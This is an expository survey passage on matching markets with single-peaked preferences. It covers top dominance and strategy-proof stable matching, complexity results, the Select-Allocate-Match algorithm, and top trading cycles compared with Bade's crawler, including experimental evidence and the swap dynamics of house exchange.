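Suppose the rule picks the men's preferred matching. Woman 2 gets man 3 but would rather have man 2, so she falsely reports the ranking 2, 1, 3. When the men propose, men 1 and 3 both start with her, and she rejects man 3. He then proposes to woman 1, who drops man 2 for him. Man 2 then proposes to woman 2, who drops man 1 and gets her favourite. Her false report leaves only one stable matching, so every other stable rule must also give her man 2.

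If the rule instead picks the matching the women prefer, man 3 can likewise get woman 2 by falsely reporting the order 2, 3, 1. So no stable rule is strategy-proof here, even though the agents can lie only about their ideal points.

### Top dominance

Woman 2's lie kept man 2 first and reversed the two men below him. In 1994, José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà proposed a condition, top dominance, that rules out such lies by restricting which rankings agents can have. A set of allowed rankings satisfies top dominance if no two of them both place an option x above options y and z but disagree on the order of y and z. Other options may come before, between or after these three.

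If the women's allowed rankings satisfy top dominance, deferred acceptance with men proposing is strategy-proof for everyone. Suppose a woman gets y, the best man who proposes to her, if she reports honestly, but gets x, whom she prefers, if she lies. The lie must rank some other proposer z above y, or the matching would not change. Since the lie makes no man better off, z still proposes to her. She ends up with x, so the lie must also rank x above z. Her true ranking has the order x, y, z and her false one has x, z, y, and top dominance rules out allowing both.

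Top dominance is a restrictive condition. Two different rankings with the same favourite always violate it, because they disagree about some pair of options below the favourite. With ten options, therefore, at most ten of the 512 single-peaked rankings can be allowed together. Women's single-peaked rankings satisfy the condition if, for example, the axis orders men by age and every woman prefers any man younger than her favourite to any man older. A woman whose favourite is the third youngest of five then ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5.

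In *Compatibility between stability and strategy-proofness with single-peaked preferences on trees*, Mandal (2023) shows when single-peaked preferences allow a stable and strategy-proof rule. The theorem assumes that each side has at least three agents, that everyone on the same side has the same set of allowed rankings, and that every option comes first in at least one of those rankings. Under these assumptions, such a rule exists exactly when the allowed rankings of at least one side satisfy top dominance. In that case, deferred acceptance is stable and strategy-proof if the other side proposes. If agents may have any single-peaked ranking, both sides violate top dominance, so no such rule exists.

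To see why the condition is necessary on a line, suppose one side's allowed rankings include both x, y, z and x, z, y. Each of y and z comes last of the three in one of these rankings, so neither can be in the middle, and x must lie between them on the axis. Some allowed ranking puts y first, and it must rank x above z, so this side also allows y, x, z. If both sides violate top dominance, each allows these three orders, and the example above uses only these, including in the false reports. One can therefore build a similar example inside any larger market by having everyone else pair off with their favourites.

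### Lying in groups

Mandal finds that the same condition determines whether a stable rule can prevent groups from lying in ways that benefit every member. Preventing group lies that benefit some members and hurt none is a stronger requirement. Under the same assumptions, no stable rule meets it when each side has five or more agents, however few single-peaked rankings are allowed.

A man can affect other people's marriages without changing his own. If he will marry woman 4 in any case, he can claim to prefer woman 1, propose to her first, and set off a series of rejections before he settles with woman 4. He loses nothing, and other people may gain.

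If agents may stay single, no rule is both stable and strategy-proof even with only two men and two women, by the same argument as for Bade's four roommates. Mandal shows that top dominance again separates the cases where such a rule exists from those where none does, under slightly different assumptions about the allowed rankings.

Top dominance gives less protection against lying when colleges admit several students each. In one of Mandal's examples, nobody can gain by lying alone, but a college with two places and a student who would otherwise have no place can both gain by lying together.

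### Checking stability

Single-peakedness does speed up checking whether a matching is stable, which takes time of order n² in general. By contiguity, the women a man prefers to his wife form an unbroken stretch of the women's axis, and the men a woman prefers to her husband form an unbroken stretch of the men's axis. A man and a woman block the matching exactly when each is in the other's stretch.

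Künnemann and colleagues' algorithm moves along the women's axis and keeps a sorted list of the men whose stretches include the current woman. If any of these men is in her stretch, the matching isn't stable. The algorithm takes O(n log n) time if it can compare any two options in constant time, without reading full preference lists. For 10,000 couples, that is about 130,000 steps instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

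They give no comparably fast method for finding a stable matching with single-peaked preferences in general. Pairing agents who are each other's favourites works for narcissistic roommates, but it does not work in general. In one of their examples, with four men and four women, the only stable matching gives nobody their first choice.

### The largest stable matching

If preference lists have ties and omit unacceptable partners, stable matchings can differ in size. Suppose woman 1 is equally happy with men 1 and 2. Man 1 accepts only her. Man 2 likes her best but also accepts woman 2, who accepts only man 2. Matching each man with the woman who has his number is stable, and so is matching man 2 with woman 1 and leaving the others single.

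Chen reports that finding the largest stable matching is NP-hard, even if no list has more than three names. It remains NP-hard when no list has a valley, which one can show by again using Independent Set, the problem of finding h points in a network such that no line joins two of them. The market contains the following people:

- Each point has a man and a woman. The man has a private partner, who is a woman, and the woman has a private partner, who is a man.
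- The point's man likes his private partner best, then the women of the points joined to his by a line, in a fixed order, and then h female selectors, whom he likes equally. The point's woman has the corresponding list of men, with the points in the same order and h male selectors at the end.
- The two private partners at a point accept each other and the person they are meant for, and like both equally.
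- The female selectors like all the points' men equally, and the male selectors like all the points' women equally.

Suppose a stable matching leaves nobody single. The female selectors then marry the men of h points. The private partners at these points have to marry each other, so the women there need other husbands. These must be the male selectors, because if one of the women married the man of a neighbouring point instead, the shared order of the points would lead, through a chain of such marriages, to a blocking pair. If a line joined two of the h points, the man of one and the woman of the other would prefer each other to their selectors and block the matching, so no such line exists.

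Conversely, suppose there are h points with no line between any two of them. We can match the men and women of these points with the selectors, and the private partners of those men and women with each other. Every other private partner is matched with the person they are meant for. This matching is stable and includes everyone, so a fast method for finding the largest stable matching would also solve Independent Set.

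Each side's axis can be arranged with private partners first, then the points' men or women in the fixed order, and then the selectors. Everyone's preferences only fall or stay level along this axis, so no list has a valley.

Single-peaked preferences also don't make it easy to choose how many places each hospital should have. *Optimal Capacity Modification for Stable Matchings with Ties* (2024) uses a stricter kind of stability, in which a pair blocks a matching if one of them gains and the other doesn't lose. Even with single-peaked preferences, it is NP-hard to decide whether hospitals can have one or two places each so that some matching is stable in this sense and gives every junior doctor a post.

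### The fairest stable matching

To compare how well the two sides do, let S_M be the sum of the ranks that men give their wives, and S_W the sum of the ranks that women give their husbands. One measure of unfairness is the difference |S_M − S_W|, and another is the larger of the two sums. In the example with three couples, the men's preferred matching has S_M = 4 and S_W = 7, and the women's preferred matching has S_M = 6 and S_W = 5. The women's preferred matching is fairer by both measures.

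Finding the fairest stable matching by either measure is NP-hard in general, even without ties. It is easy if there is only one stable matching. Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2022) point out in *Unique stable matchings* that one can check this by running deferred acceptance once with each side proposing. If both runs give the same matching, it is the only stable one.

Single-peaked markets can have too many stable matchings to check one by one. Suppose a market is divided into groups of two men and two women, with the men in each group adjacent on the men's axis and the women adjacent on the women's axis. Everyone prefers anyone in their own group to anyone outside it. Within each group, the men have different favourites, and each woman prefers the man who prefers the other woman. Each group then has two stable matchings, so a market of 50 groups has at least 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.

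Researchers have found methods for other restrictions by studying how stable matchings are related. The men's preferred stable matching can be turned into any other through a series of rotations, in which several couples exchange partners, leaving the men involved worse off and the women better off. Some rotations can happen only after others. Cheng and Rosenbaum (2020), in *Stable Matchings with Restricted Preferences*, show that if people nearly agree in their rankings, the rotations depend on each other simply enough that an algorithm can process them while tracking only a few at a time. If the ranks that any two men give the same woman differ by fewer than k places, and likewise for women ranking men, finding the fairest stable matching takes 2^(O(k²)) × n⁶ time, which is polynomial for any fixed k.

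Single-peaked rankings can differ widely. Two people whose peaks are at opposite ends of the axis have exactly opposite rankings, so this method may be no faster than checking every stable matching.

Another method, comparing every stable matching, is practical for a very narrow class of single-peaked preferences. In this class, each side has a single measured quality, such as income, and each agent wants a partner with as much or as little of it as possible. *The Complexity of Approximately Counting Stable Matchings* (2010) shows that the rotations can then happen in only one order, so there is only one more stable matching than there are rotations. No known result seems to settle whether the fairest stable matching is easy to find for single-peaked preferences in general.

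### Splitting a unit of work

Agents can also have single-peaked preferences over how much of a shared task they do. In *Stable Sharing*, Nicolò, Salmaso and colleagues (2023) consider an even number of agents who must form pairs, with each pair completing one unit of work, as when two people share a full-time job. Agents care only about their own share of the work, not about who their partner is. Two agents, whether or not they are already partners, block an allocation if they could agree on a split that both prefer to their present shares.

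Starting by pairing agents whose peaks add up to nearly 1 can fail. Suppose the peaks are 0, 0.4, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.74, and all agents prefer shares closer to their peaks. This method pairs 0.4 with 0.74, 0.42 with 0.43, and 0 with 0.41.

No stable allocation has these pairs. If one did, everyone outside the first pair would do half. The agent with peak 0.74 would do exactly 0.74, because otherwise the agent with peak 0 would offer to do the remaining 0.26. The agent with peak 0.4 would then do only 0.26, and would rather do 0.51 with the agent whose peak is 0.41. That agent would also gain, by doing 0.49 instead of half. It is stable for the agents with peaks 0 and 0.74 to pair up and do 0.26 and 0.74, and for the other four to do half each.

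### The Select-Allocate-Match algorithm

Nicolò and colleagues prove that a stable and Pareto-optimal allocation always exists if preferences are single-peaked and continuous (a tiny change in an agent's share never causes a jump in how much they like it). Their Select-Allocate-Match algorithm finds one in O(n²) time.

An agent is low if their peak is below one half, and high otherwise. When a low and a high agent work together, the low agent does a share x of the task and the high agent does 1 − x. An agent's improvement set contains every x from 0 to 0.5 that would give them a share they strictly prefer to their present one.

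An allocation is stable if no low agent's improvement set overlaps a high agent's, and no improvement set contains one half. The first condition prevents a low and a high agent from blocking with a split in which the low agent does less than half. In any other split, some low agent does at least half or some high agent does at most half. If that agent gained, they would also gain from doing exactly half, because half is on the same side of their peak and at least as close to it. The second condition rules this out.

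The algorithm works as follows:

1. If there are more agents of one type, pair the surplus agents with each other and have each do half. If preferences are symmetric around the peak, these are the agents of that type whose peaks are closest to half.
2. Select an agent from those who remain. Priority goes to any agent whose ideal x is above the lowest point in the improvement sets of matched agents of the other type. Among these agents, or among everyone if there are none, choose the one whose peak is closest to half.
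3. Allocate the selected agent their ideal x, or the lowest point in the improvement sets of matched agents of their own type, if that is smaller.
4. Match them with an agent of the other type. If preferences are symmetric, this is again the agent whose peak is closest to half. Repeat from step 2 until everyone has a partner.

If an agent's preferences aren't symmetric around their peak, steps 1 and 4 depend on which share on the other side of the peak the agent likes as much as the one offered.

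Suppose six agents with symmetric preferences have peaks 0.18, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.9. There are three low and three high agents, so there is no surplus. The algorithm forms these pairs:

| Peaks | Shares | Low agent's improvement set | High agent's improvement set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 and 0.65 | 0.45 and 0.55 | Empty | Between 0.25 and 0.45 |
| 0.2 and 0.66 | 0.25 and 0.75 | Between 0.15 and 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.43 |
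| 0.18 and 0.9 | 0.15 and 0.85 | Between 0.15 and 0.21 | Between 0.05 and 0.15 |

The agent with peak 0.45 is closest to half and gets their ideal share. The algorithm next selects the agent with peak 0.66, whose ideal x is 0.34. It lowers x to 0.25, the lowest point in the first high agent's improvement set. At x = 0.34, the low partner would want to do less and could block with the agent whose peak is 0.65. For the last pair, it selects the agent with peak 0.18 and lowers x to 0.15 in the same way. The low agents' improvement sets don't overlap the high agents', so the allocation is stable.

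Stability alone doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality. Suppose four agents have peaks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The agent with peak 0.1 does 0.1 of a task and the agent with peak 0.8 does the rest, while the agent with peak 0.2 does 0.2 of another task and the agent with peak 0.9 does the rest. This allocation is stable because both low-peak agents have their ideal shares. But if they exchanged partners, all four agents could have their ideal shares.

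### When no stable allocation exists

Without single-peakedness, a stable allocation may not exist. In an example from Nicolò and colleagues, three agents have a peak of 0.49, a fourth has a peak at 0.01 and a fifth at 0.98. The sixth is happier the further their share is from half, in either direction. Any two of the first three agents suit each other, and so do any two of the last three. Since each group has an odd number of members, at least one pair must contain an agent from each group.

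Suppose an agent with peak 0.49 works with the agent whose peak is 0.01. Their peaks add up to only 0.5, so one of them must do a share at least 0.25 away from their peak. If that is the agent with peak 0.49, the other two agents with that peak must have their ideal shares. Otherwise, this agent could offer 0.49 to one who doesn't and do 0.51. So those two must be working with the fifth and sixth agents, who each do 0.51. But the fifth and sixth agents would rather work together and do 0.98 and 0.02. Every other case also leads to a blocking pair.

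Continuity of preferences matters too. Suppose two agents have a peak of 0.7 and four have a peak of 0.41. The four prefer any share above 0.3 and up to 0.41 to a share of 0.5, but they prefer a share slightly above 0.5 to a share of exactly 0.3.

In a stable allocation, each agent with peak 0.7 would have to work with one of the four. The other two of the four would work together, so at least one of them, say A, would do half or more. If the partner of an agent with peak 0.7 did more than 0.3, A could offer to do slightly less than that partner, which the agent with peak 0.7 would prefer. If the partner did exactly 0.3, the partner would rather leave and do slightly more than half with A, who would also gain. So no allocation is stable.

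Select-Allocate-Match isn't strategy-proof. Suppose four agents have symmetric preferences with peaks 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.4. The agents with peaks 0.57 and 0.58 are the surplus and do half each. If the agent with peak 0.58 reports 0.6, the other two high agents become the surplus. The agent who lied then works with the low agent and does 0.6, which is 0.02 from their true peak instead of 0.08. Nicolò and colleagues leave open whether any strategy-proof rule always gives a stable and Pareto-optimal allocation.

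## Exchanging houses: top trading cycles and the crawler

In a housing market, owners trade their houses without using money. Workers who exchange shifts and residents who exchange parking spaces face the same problem. If the houses differ mainly in size, and each owner has an ideal size, the owners' preferences are plausibly single-peaked.

### Top trading cycles

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced this model in 1974, along with a procedure they credited to David Gale. In each round, every owner points to the owner of their favourite remaining house, which may be their own. Anyone who follows the arrows eventually comes back to an owner they have already visited, so there is always at least one cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes the house they point to and leaves, and the others point again.

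Suppose owners 1, 2 and 3 start with houses h1, h2 and h3 respectively, numbered in order of size. The table shows the owners' rankings and the results of top trading cycles and of the crawler, a more recent rule.

| | Ranking | Top trading cycles | Crawler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner 1 | h3, h2, h1 | h3 | h2 |
| Owner 2 | h3, h2, h1 | h2 | h3 |
| Owner 3 | h1, h2, h3 | h1 | h1 |

Under top trading cycles, owners 1 and 2 both point to owner 3, who points to owner 1. Owners 1 and 3 form a cycle and swap houses, and owner 2 keeps h2.

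The procedure never leaves an owner worse off, because an owner's house stays available to them until they leave. The result is also Pareto-optimal. Owners who leave in the first round get their favourite houses, those who leave in the second get their favourites among the remaining houses, and so on, so nobody can gain without taking a house from someone who left earlier and making that person worse off.

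Lying doesn't help either. An owner could only do better with a house that left in an earlier round, in a cycle of other owners, and that cycle forms whatever this owner reports.

Groups of owners also have no reason to trade on their own. A group blocks an assignment if its members could redistribute the houses they brought so that at least one of them gains and none loses. The strict core is the set of assignments that no group can block. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) cites a 1977 theorem that top trading cycles always produces the only assignment in the strict core.

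In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that when owners can rank houses in any strict order, top trading cycles is the only rule that is strategy-proof, Pareto-optimal and leaves nobody worse off. Bade's *Matching with single-peaked preferences* (2018) gives a new proof that shows where the theorem needs unrestricted rankings.

For the three owners, suppose owner 1 reports the ranking h3, h1, h2 and owner 3 reports h1, h3, h2, so that each accepts only the other's house or their own. A rule with the three properties must let them swap. If owner 1 now reports honestly, the rule must still give owner 1 h3, since otherwise owner 1 would gain by lying. Owner 3 must then get h1, the only remaining house they accept. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, the two must also swap when both are honest.

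On the axis h1, h2, h3, the ranking h3, h1, h2 is not single-peaked because it puts the middle house, h2, last. With single-peaked preferences, an owner of h1 who would accept h3 must also accept h2, so the proof fails at its first step.

### The crawler

Bade's crawler is another rule with all three properties when preferences are single-peaked. It works as follows:

1. Go through the owners from the smallest house to the largest, and stop at the first one who doesn't want a larger house. If everyone before the last owner wants a larger one, stop at the last.
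2. Give this owner their favourite remaining house, which may be the one they already hold.
3. If they chose a smaller house, everyone from that house up to the one just below theirs moves up by one house.
4. Remove the owner and their chosen house, and start again from the smallest house left.

In the example, owners 1 and 2 want a larger house, so the crawler stops at owner 3, who takes h1. Owner 1 moves up to h2 and owner 2 to h3. In the next round, owner 1 still wants a larger house, but owner 2 keeps h3, so owner 1 is left with h2.

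The result is always Pareto-optimal, because owners leave one at a time, each with their favourite of the remaining houses. Nobody ends up worse off, because an owner moves up only after declining to stop, which they do only if they prefer the next larger house.

Both results in the example are Pareto-optimal. Each gives two owners their favourites, and the remaining owner could gain only by taking h3 from someone who likes it best. But the crawler's result isn't in the strict core, because owners 1 and 3 could swap the houses they brought. Owner 1 would then get h3 instead of h2, and owner 3 would still get h1.

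Owner 3 gains nothing from that swap and might not bother. With four owners, though, both members of a blocking pair can gain. Suppose owners 1 and 2 prefer larger houses, and owners 3 and 4 prefer smaller ones. The crawler gives h1 to owner 3, h2 to owner 4, h3 to owner 1 and h4 to owner 2. Owners 1 and 4 would both do better by swapping their original houses, as they do under top trading cycles, where owner 1 gets h4 and owner 4 gets h1.

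Bade compares the crawler to the way hermit crabs change shells. When crabs find an empty shell that is too big for them, they may wait beside it in order of size. When a crab that fits the shell arrives, it moves in, the largest crab in the queue takes the newcomer's old shell, and each of the others takes the shell of the next larger crab.

When owners are indifferent between some houses, the crawler can produce an assignment that is not Pareto-optimal. Suppose owner 1 likes h2 best, owner 3 likes h3 best, and owner 2 is equally happy with all three houses. The only Pareto-optimal assignment that leaves nobody worse off gives h2 to owner 1 and h1 to owner 2. If the organiser breaks owner 2's tie in favour of h2, the crawler leaves owner 2 there and owner 1 can't have it. Bade shows that every fixed way of breaking ties fails on some example with three owners. An extended version, the circle-crawler,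 always produces a Pareto-optimal assignment. It lets owners move provisionally between equally good houses and makes assignments final only when an earlier arrangement recurs.

### When honesty is obviously best

Strategy-proofness helps only if people recognise that honesty is their best choice. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stronger condition, obvious strategy-proofness, for procedures in which people choose one after another. At every choice, the worst possible result of honesty must be at least as good as the best possible result of any lie. A person can then see that honesty is safe without working out what others might do.

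For example, in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains, a bidder should obviously stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them, but seeing why takes more thought.

One can run the crawler as a series of simple questions. Each owner in turn may either choose a house no larger than the one they hold or pass. Only the holder of the largest remaining house can't pass. There are two cases:

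- If the owner's favourite remaining house is no larger than their current one, they can take it immediately, and no lie can lead to anything better.
- If their favourite is larger, passing guarantees that they end up with their current house, their favourite or something in between. Choosing now can only give them their current house or a smaller one. Their preferences rise towards the favourite, so even the worst result of passing is at least as good as the best result of choosing.

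Top trading cycles has no obviously strategy-proof version with four or more owners, even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose owners 1 and 2 want larger houses and owners 3 and 4 want smaller ones. These directions don't determine the result, so in any version one of the owners must eventually give more detail. Suppose owner 1 must answer a question, and her answer would be different if she liked h4 best than if she liked h2 best.

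If owner 1 favours h4 and says so, the worst case is that owner 2 also wants h4, owner 4 wants h3 and owner 3 wants h2. Those three trade among themselves, and owner 1 keeps h1. If owner 1 pretends to favour h2, the best case is that owner 2 wants h3 and owner 3 wants h1, and owner 1 gets h2. Since the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, honesty isn't obviously best. A similar problem arises whichever owner gets the first detailed question. With three owners, Bade finds a version in which honesty is obviously best, where the owner of the middle house is questioned first.

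Single-peaked preferences don't always make obvious strategy-proofness possible. Bade notes that even the median voting rule has no obviously strategy-proof version.

### Do people behave more honestly?

In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) tested experimentally whether this difference affects behaviour. In each of 20 rounds, groups of five people exchanged five items, with single-peaked preferences that the experimenters assigned. Some of the 200 participants submitted full rankings to one of the two rules, while others made choices in stages.

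In the staged crawler, participants first choose between their own item and its neighbours. Two neighbours who choose each other's items swap. From then on, each participant only decides whether to stop or to continue in the same direction. Of the four procedures, only this one was obviously strategy-proof.

The experimenters chose cases in which honest participants would get the same items under every procedure, so any differences had to come from behaviour. Welfare in the table is the participants' total score as a percentage of what they would have scored if they had all been honest.

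| | Welfare | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawler, in stages | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |
| Crawler, full rankings | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Top trading cycles, in stages | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Top trading cycles, full rankings | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |

The staged crawler did best on welfare, but staging alone can't explain this, since top trading cycles did worse in stages than with full rankings. The gap in honest first choices is harder to interpret, because an honest first choice in the staged crawler only requires moving in the right direction, while in the other procedures it requires picking the favourite out of five items.

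Chernulich and colleagues ran only two sessions for each procedure. When they allowed for similarities between people in the same session, the staged crawler's welfare advantage over top trading cycles with full rankings was no longer statistically significant.

### Three equivalences

The crawler starts from the smallest house. Bade described a version that starts from the largest house as a separate rule. Tamura and Hosseini (2022), in *The crawler*, prove that the two versions always give the same result, so the choice of starting end does not favour owners at either end of the axis.

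In the example with three owners, a scan from the top passes over owner 3, who wants a smaller house, and stops at owner 2, who takes h3. Owner 3 moves down to h2. Owner 1 then takes h2, since it is larger than h1, and owner 3 moves down again to h1, which gives the same assignment as before.

The proof uses the fact that if two neighbours each prefer the other's house, letting them swap before the crawler starts doesn't change its result, whether it scans up or down. If the first owner at whom the upward scan stops wants a smaller house, everyone between them and that house wants to move up. This owner can therefore swap with one neighbour after another until they hold their favourite house. Both scans let an owner who already holds their favourite house keep it, so both give this owner the same house. The same argument applies to the remaining owners.

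Tamura and Hosseini also prove that if a profile has several axes, the crawler gives the same result on all of them. An organiser who has to work out an axis from the owners' rankings can therefore use whichever axis the algorithm returns.

Tamura and Hosseini's third result concerns houses that nobody owns yet. An organiser could hand them out at random, with every assignment equally likely, and then run the crawler. Or the organiser could use random priority, in which people choose in a random order and each takes their favourite remaining house. Each final assignment is as likely under one method as under the other. To prove this, they pair each starting assignment with its own order of choosing that leads to the same final assignment.

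Earlier work had shown that top trading cycles with random starting houses is also equivalent to random priority. Top trading cycles and the crawler are therefore equivalent when the starting houses are random, though they can treat the same owners very differently when the starting houses are given.

### What singles out the crawler

The crawler and top trading cycles share the three classic properties, so another property is needed to tell them apart. *Object reallocation problems under single-peaked preferences* uses the one about neighbours who swap early, which top trading cycles lacks. If owners 2 and 3 in the example swap before the procedure starts, owner 2 keeps h3 and owner 1 trades h1 for h2. This is the same result the crawler gives, and it is better for owner 2 and worse for owner 1 than the result of top trading cycles without the swap.

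*Object reallocation problems under single-peaked preferences* (2022) proves that the crawler is the only strategy-proof, non-bossy rule that leaves nobody worse off and is unaffected by such swaps. A rule is non-bossy if no owner can change what others get without changing which house they get themselves. A second theorem replaces strategy-proofness and non-bossiness with separability, another invariance condition.

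The crawler is not the only obviously strategy-proof rule. In *Obviously Strategy-proof Rules for Object Reallocation*, Tamura shows that the crawler-jumper rules, a family based on the crawler, are exactly the rules that are obviously strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal and leave nobody worse off.

### Rewarding owners of popular houses

One objection to the crawler is that it does too little for people whose houses others want. Liu and Zeng (2026) study this idea of fairness in *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*. They first set aside anyone who likes their own house best, and repeat this with those who remain. An owner who is left is acclaimed if their house is someone else's favourite.

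Top trading cycles gives each acclaimed owner a house they like at least as much as the house of anyone whose favourite is the acclaimed owner's house. If there are exactly two acclaimed owners, it gives both their favourites. In the example with four owners, these are owners 1 and 4, whose houses are at the two ends of the axis. The crawler gives neither of them their favourite.

The crawler does meet a weaker standard: if everyone else likes one owner's house best, that owner gets their own favourite. If their favourite is smaller than the house they own, an upward scan passes over everyone below them, since all those owners want this larger house, and stops at this owner. If their favourite is larger, a downward scan stops at this owner in the same way, and both scans give the same result.

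Liu and Zeng prove that even this weak standard requires single-peaked preferences if the set of allowed rankings is rich enough. An obviously strategy-proof rule can then meet the standard, be Pareto-optimal and leave nobody worse off only if all the allowed rankings are single-peaked on one axis.

With four or more owners, no such rule can always give both of two acclaimed owners their favourites, even when preferences are single-peaked. An organiser who wants to guarantee both their favourites must therefore give up obvious strategy-proofness or one of the other two properties. Liu and Zeng propose a rule, Designator, that always gives at least one of the two their favourite, with priority for an owner whose house everyone else likes best.

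### Equilibria with dishonest reports

Even under a strategy-proof rule, people may settle on dishonest reports in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. For example, if everyone claims to like their own house best, no owner can get a trade by being honest alone, so they all keep their houses.

*The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026) proves that, under the crawler, each owner likes the honest result at least as much as the result of any such equilibrium. The equilibrium in which nobody moves is the worst for everyone. The results in between form a lattice. Taking any two of them and giving each owner the better of their two houses produces another possible assignment that is also an equilibrium. The same is true if each owner gets the worse of the two.

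Suppose owners 1 and 2 each like the other's house best, and so do owners 3 and 4. There are then four equilibrium results: both pairs swap, neither pair swaps, only owners 1 and 2 swap, or only owners 3 and 4 swap.

Top trading cycles lacks this structure. Suppose owners 1 and 2 rank the houses h3, h2, h1, and owner 3 ranks them h2, h1, h3. If all three report honestly, owners 2 and 3 swap and owner 1 keeps h1. But if owner 2 claims to like h2 best and owner 3 claims to like h1 best, owners 1 and 3 swap, and no owner can gain by changing only their own report. Owner 1 does better in this equilibrium than when everyone is honest.

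### Lying in groups

Obvious strategy-proofness also means that no group can lie in a way that benefits every member. The first member to lie can't get a better result than the worst they could have got by being honest, whatever the others do afterwards.

Doi and colleagues study a weaker requirement, for people who don't fully understand a rule but know its best and worst possible results. A rule is not obviously manipulable if no one can improve their best case or their worst case by lying. In housing markets this requirement excludes very little. With single-peaked preferences, it is met by every rule that leaves nobody worse off and no two owners who would both gain by swapping their final houses.

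They therefore introduce a stronger version that applies to groups. With unrestricted preferences, top trading cycles is the only rule that meets this version and the two conditions about losses and swaps. The same holds for single-dipped preferences, where an owner likes a house more the further it is from their least favourite. Doi and colleagues don't prove a corresponding result for single-peaked preferences.

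### Checking an assignment quickly

An organiser may want to know whether an existing assignment is Pareto-optimal. With strict preferences, it is Pareto-optimal exactly when no group of owners could all gain by trading in a cycle. The general method looks for such a cycle among all the trades owners would accept, which takes O(n²) time for n owners.

Running the crawler also shows whether the assignment is Pareto-optimal, because the crawler changes the assignment exactly when it isn't. But this can be just as slow. If every owner likes the next larger house best and the last owner likes their own, the crawler goes through all the remaining owners in every round.

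Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Procedure to Check Pareto-Optimality in House Markets with Single-Peaked Preferences*, present a faster variant, the Diver, which doesn't return to the start each time. It goes through the owners once from left to right and asks about the houses that remain:

- If an owner wants a smaller house, the Diver stops and reports that the assignment isn't Pareto-optimal.
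- If an owner wants a larger house, they wait, and the Diver moves on.
- If an owner likes their own house best, they leave with it. The Diver then goes back to the nearest waiting owner and asks whether they would still like to move to the next larger house. If not, they also leave with their own house, and the Diver asks the waiting owner before them. It resumes the scan as soon as someone says yes or nobody is left waiting.

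If everyone leaves with their own house, the assignment is Pareto-optimal, since each owner left with their favourite of the remaining houses. If someone wants a smaller house, they can take it while each waiting owner from that house upwards moves up one house, and all of them gain.

In the original example, owners 1 and 2 wait and owner 3 wants h1, so the starting assignment isn't Pareto-optimal. The Diver can also check the crawler's result, in which owner 3 has h1, owner 1 has h2 and owner 2 has h3. Owner 3 leaves with h1, owner 1 waits, and owner 2 leaves with h3. The Diver then returns to owner 1, who leaves with h2 because no larger house is left.

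The Diver takes O(n) time. Each question during a step back either permanently removes an owner or ends that step, so the number of extra questions is proportional to n. Beynier and colleagues also measure how much information the owners must provide. The Diver needs at most 4n bits. For a thousand owners, that is 4,000 bits, while their bound for the crawler is about 510,000.

These savings depend on knowing the axis and being able to ask owners directly instead of reading their full rankings.

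### Trading in pairs

Both rules can require many owners to move at once, and a long chain of moves fails if one person pulls out. Kidney exchange programmes usually limit trades to two or three pairs for this reason. A simpler approach is to let any two owners swap whenever both would gain, until no such pair is left.

With unrestricted preferences, this process can get stuck. Suppose owner 1 ranks the houses h2, h1, h3, owner 2 ranks them h3, h2, h1, and owner 3 ranks them h1, h3, h2. A three-way trade would give everyone their favourite, but no two owners would both gain by swapping.

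Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2019) prove in *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* that when preferences are single-peaked, an assignment is Pareto-optimal once no pair of agents wants to swap.

To see why, suppose an assignment isn't Pareto-optimal, so that some group could trade among themselves and all gain. Among this group's houses, an owner who would gain from a larger one must also prefer the next larger one to their own, because single-peaked preferences can't fall and then rise. The same is true for smaller houses. The holder of the group's smallest house wants to move up, and the holder of its largest wants to move down. So at some point in the group's size order, an owner who wants to move up comes just before one who wants to move down, and both would gain by swapping.

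The process ends after at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps, because each swap moves two owners up their own rankings by at least one place and none of the n owners can rise more than n − 1 places. Beynier and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal result is no longer guaranteed if the allowed rankings include all the single-peaked ones and any others.

The result can depend on who meets first. In the original example with three owners, if owners 1 and 3 swap first, the process ends there with the result of top trading cycles. If owners 2 and 3 swap first, owners 1 and 3 then swap as well, which gives the crawler's result. In general, for each rule, some sequence of swaps leads to its result.

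However, swaps can't reach every Pareto-optimal assignment that leaves nobody worse off. Suppose owners 1 and 3 rank the houses h2, h1, h3, and owner 2 ranks them h3, h2, h1. At first only owners 2 and 3 want to swap. Owner 3 then has h2 and refuses any further trade, so owner 1 keeps h1. Giving h2 to owner 1, h3 to owner 2 and h1 to owner 3 would also be Pareto-optimal and leave nobody worse off, but no sequence of swaps produces this assignment.

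Swap procedures are simple, but Beynier and colleagues show that owners can gain by lying under a large class of them. Top trading cycles and the crawler, by contrast, are strategy-proof.

Pareto-optimality does not ensure high welfare either. Suppose each owner scores n points for getting their favourite house, n − 1 for their second choice, and so on, and welfare is the sum of these scores. In any Pareto-optimal assignment, the owners can be ordered so that the first has their favourite house, the second has their favourite of the remaining houses, and so on. The kth owner therefore has at worst their kth choice, so the average score is at least (n + 1)/2, which is more than half the maximum.

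The average can be that low. Suppose owner 1, who has the smallest house, prefers smaller houses to larger ones. Every other owner ranks the houses smaller than their own first, from largest to smallest, then their own, then the larger ones. No two owners want to swap, yet with ten owners, they hold their 5.5th choice on average. If owner 1 took the largest house and everyone else moved down by one, the average would be 1.9, but owner 1 would go from first choice to last. No rule that protects owners from losses can make this change, so top trading cycles and the crawler do no better here than swaps.

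Such cases may be unusual. In experiments with computer-generated single-peaked preferences, Beynier and colleagues found that swaps did well on average for both the average owner and the worst-off one.

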